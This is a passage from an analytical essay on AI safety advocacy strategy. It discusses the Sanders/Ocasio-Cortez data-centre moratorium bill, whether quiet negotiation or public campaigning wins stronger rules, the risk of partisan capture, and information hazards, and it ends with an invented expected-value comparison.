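Leicht's main example is a bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced in March 2026. He credits AI safety advocates with drawing the two politicians to the subject earlier, but calls the result an "ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

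- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them before release, so that they do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and have the local community's approval.

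The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would at first apply to almost every other country, including American allies.

The bill's text supports much of Leicht's criticism. Existing data centres could keep running, and the bill does not limit what companies train in them. Products need approval before release, so a model that a company used only internally would not need it. Preventing job displacement is such a demanding condition that Congress might never meet it, though a later Congress could repeal the moratorium.

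Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge added other objections in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. The definition of an AI data centre includes any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or high-powered server racks, so it would cover many sites that mainly run ordinary cloud services. Construction could also move abroad. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, building continued elsewhere in the region. The export ban is meant to prevent this, but Purser thought it would waste American influence over chips on domestic labour and environmental demands.

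Sanders defends the moratorium mainly as a way to gain time to understand the risks and protect workers and democracy, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Critics in both parties reply that it would hold the United States back in a race with China. Other defenders treat the bill as a way to build a coalition. One reader of Purser's article suggested that people worried about the environment or jobs might listen to a warning about AI's larger dangers if it came with a bill that addressed their concerns. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that a moratorium would give local campaigners the halt they want and everyone else something to bargain with.

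There is little sign so far that the bill has led its supporters to worry about catastrophe. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House office in June, summarised the safety condition much as Sanders's office had in March, but replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability", though Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm" to society. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group leading the campaign, provides a form letter in *Congress: No New Data Centers!* that is about electricity, water and the climate. When House Democrats gathered in November to call for the bill's passage, Representative Chellie Pingree made a similar case, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

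Sanders himself moved the other way in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a separate bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. This bill deals with the technology directly and leaves out most of the moratorium's other demands, so publicity did not prevent a more focused proposal. But its definition of superintelligence is still imprecise, and developers would need to know what it covers because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The definition includes any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which might or might not cover a model that beats people at mathematics but cannot run a business.

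### Do companies win the quiet contests?

The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues for campaigning: "Money wins quiet fights but votes can win much louder ones." It argues that the industry can delay a rule before anyone writes it, weaken it during drafting and undo it after it passes, and that only an organised public can match this pressure. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued that AI safety groups relied too much on working inside the system, where they risk adopting the views of the companies they depend on for access and jobs.

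Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager, now an adviser to the populist group Guardrails Alliance, argues in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) that any rule strong enough to reduce extinction risk will also reduce profits, so advocates should not expect help from any leading developer, including Anthropic. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But SB 53 demands little of developers, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a costly rule.

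PauseAI, a separate organisation from PauseAI US, emphasises politicians' incentives. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it, but does nothing because no constituent has ever written to her about it. They say that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support. Such a reply can also be a polite refusal. They wrote the essay partly to raise money, but their reasoning fits the evidence that legislators follow majorities more closely on salient issues.

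Quiet negotiation has a mixed record. California's SB 53 lost its audit requirement and most of its penalties in private talks, as the campaigners would predict. But the pandemic preparedness laws of 2006 and 2022 passed with bipartisan support and little public interest. No rich industry stood to lose from those laws, and some drug companies stood to gain. Quiet work therefore seems most promising where a rule has few powerful opponents, which is not usually true of strict rules on AI developers.

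Leicht rejects the comparison of AI safety groups to small charities fighting the tobacco industry, because the safety groups are well funded and have access to policymakers. Election spending in 2026 supports his view. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million, but by October it had reported a quarter without new donations, while safety groups had become a major source of campaign money (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). However, the safety groups showed this strength in public election campaigns, so it gives little reason to avoid such campaigns.

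Public pressure has changed what politicians are willing to discuss. One director of the environmental group Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea of a national data-centre moratorium when the group first called for one in October 2025. By August 2026, candidates of both parties were calling for state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Axios also asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI itself, and none supported it. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, replied that a pause was fine but asked what would come after it.

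It is harder to show that pressure has changed frontier AI policy. In September 2025 two protesters went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks, asking it to stop releasing models if every other company did the same. Four months later a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause that all companies joined, and he said, "I think so." One of the protesters considers the strike a success, but Hassabis may already have held that view, and his answer committed the company to nothing. Insiders also have trouble proving their influence. In the discussion of *The invisible side of AI governance*, an author who works with a French AI safety centre accepts that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders then used.

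The two strategies also depend on each other. Leicht says it is rational for advocates to seek publicity if the industry opposes every compromise. He also wants companies to negotiate now, because he expects them to get worse rules once populists take up the issue. That threat is credible only if someone can organise the public.

Leicht and supporters of a pause disagree partly about whether those supporters could control the result. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people worried about extinction should join it and try to steer it. Leicht agrees that it is forming, but he thinks these people have only enough influence to attach their cause to it, not to secure the international agreement that would make a pause useful. The data-centre campaign's emphasis on bills and water supports him, though that campaign is only about a year old.

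### Is it democratic to keep an issue quiet?

Leicht's strategy would delay the public's say on a technology that may affect everyone's survival. It would also let a few donors help decide which subjects candidates talk about. Bernie Sanders makes the opposing case in his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), where he says a handful of billionaires should not make these decisions and calls for "serious public debate and democratic oversight".

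Leicht writes that this objection troubles him too. He answers that elected representatives in a republic are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge what they did. He would give them until at least the next presidential election.

That is a fair description of how most laws pass, since few voters follow the details of banking or aviation rules. It is a weaker defence of spending money to keep politicians from talking about a subject, because voters cannot judge a record that no candidate mentions. If the rules fail to prevent a catastrophe, the voters' judgement also comes too late. Large majorities already say they want stricter rules, so the delay does more than give people time to form a view.

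Even when a law gets little news coverage, legislators can publish drafts, hold hearings and disclose who asked for each change. California's private talks over SB 53 did not meet that standard. Such openness would answer much of the democratic objection, and it would do little harm to Leicht's strategy unless the compromise would collapse if people knew about it.

### Avoiding capture by one party

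Advocates who seek publicity have several ideas for keeping AI safety from becoming one party's cause. One is to use separate messengers for each party, so that conservatives hear about AI from conservatives. The best evidence comes from climate change. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg et al., 2021) tested a month of online videos, designed to appeal to Republicans, in two competitive congressional districts. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by people rose by several percentage points. The study did not measure whether Republican politicians changed their votes.

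Garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, supports funding groups on both the left and the right, and thinks advocates worry too much about partisan champions. Garrison argues that a politician who adopts a popular issue benefits from it without tainting it. The main examples are President Trump's tariffs and another unpopular policy, both of which he retreated from after Democrats attacked them. But a president dropping an unpopular policy is different from the other party's legislators voting for a new rule. The research on climate coverage is also evidence against this view, since Republican voters became more doubtful partly in reaction to Democrats.

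Leicht also warned that opponents can trace the funding of groups created for each audience and use it to dismiss all public support as manufactured, including support that already existed. Organisations with their own members and reasons for caring, such as youth or artists' groups, are less exposed to this charge.

A second proposal, from *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, is that safety organisations take no position on unrelated issues and that their public representatives keep their opinions on those issues to themselves. The essay compares the movement to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, so that people start to doubt she believes her own warning.

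An experiment in Floyd Zhang (2023), *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, supports this advice. Zhang told some of about 4,000 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, so it did not offset the loss.

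Policy packages can work differently from endorsements. In a 2020 survey experiment, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes found that adding measures such as affordable housing or a higher minimum wage to a climate plan increased public support for it. This is the best evidence for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's approach. But public support does not guarantee that a law will last. Democrats passed the main American climate law of 2022 without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits three years later.

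Alliances can also annoy the people they are meant to attract. The labour writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left. A programmer worried about extinction complained that most speeches at the joint march in London in February were generic attacks on big technology companies. Groups can cooperate on a single vote without adopting the rest of each other's programmes, as many did against preemption.

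The third proposal is to rely on neutral experts. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, legislators in both parties were open to academics, and Newsom relied on an expert report when he signed SB 53. But COVID-19 showed that one party can quickly stop regarding officials as neutral once their advice becomes burdensome to follow. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for its developers, so both supporters and opponents of a rule have reason to distrust them.

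### When publicity reaches the wrong people

In biosecurity, another reason for restraint is that publicity can create information hazards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as risks that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, where pointing to an idea increases the danger even though the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm may not know which of many possibilities are worth pursuing, and he can learn from experts' alarm that a particular one is.

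There is some evidence that public warnings about a weapon can lead hostile groups to seek it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Al-Qaeda never managed to use such weapons, but the attention did start an effort to acquire them.

The hazard depends on what is publicized. Campaigning for mask stockpiles, better disease surveillance or stricter laboratory inspections gives an attacker almost no useful information. A detailed public account of which attack the country is least prepared for could help an attacker. Advocates can therefore campaign openly for safeguards and discuss particular weaknesses only with the officials and researchers who need to know about them. The same distinction applies to warnings that AI models could help people build weapons,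 but a warning that a model might escape human control is much less useful to a malicious person.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Voters cannot verify a threat that officials refuse to describe, and an agency could use secrecy to hide its own failures. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw more attention to it.

### A worked comparison

An invented example shows which assumptions divide the two sides. Suppose that advocates of a safety rule can negotiate quietly or campaign in public. The quiet route has a 30% chance of producing a rule worth 10 units of safety, and otherwise produces nothing. The public route has a 60% chance of a rule worth 4, because publicity makes it less precise, and a 15% chance of a backlash that costs 6. In the remaining 25% of cases nothing changes. The expected values are

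quiet: 0.30 × 10 = 3

public: 0.60 × 4 − 0.15 × 6 = 1.5.

The quiet route is twice as good as seeking public attention, even though it fails more than two-thirds of the time. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Quiet route | Public route |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| The public route has no risk of backlash | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| The rule won in public is worth 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
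| The quiet route has only a 10% chance | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| The rule won quietly is worth only 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Removing backlash entirely, a subject advocates often argue about, would not be enough to make the public route better here. A more successful campaign would not be enough either, because the public route would be worth only 2.5 even if every case without a backlash produced a rule. The quality of the rule matters more, and the public route becomes the better choice once its rule is worth more than 6.5. Leicht's advice to prepare good proposals in advance would therefore also help the campaigners he disagrees with.

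The last two rows are closer to how the campaigners see the problem. Elmore's side doubts that the industry will allow a strong rule in private negotiation, so it would give quiet work a lower chance of success. Supporters of a pause also think that the rules quiet negotiation can win, such as transparency and audits, would do little to prevent extinction. Leicht would accept neither assumption, so the two sides could choose different routes even if they agreed on every other number.

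Advocates can also try both, and the order matters. If they negotiate first and campaign publicly only if that fails, the expected value is 3 + 0.70 × 1.5 = 4.05, more than either route alone. This assumes that a failed negotiation has no downside and leaves the public campaign as promising as before. Going public first is harder to reverse, because companies and politicians who have publicly taken sides have less room to compromise. But negotiating first takes time, and someone who expects dangerous AI within a year or two may doubt that there would be enough left for a public campaign.
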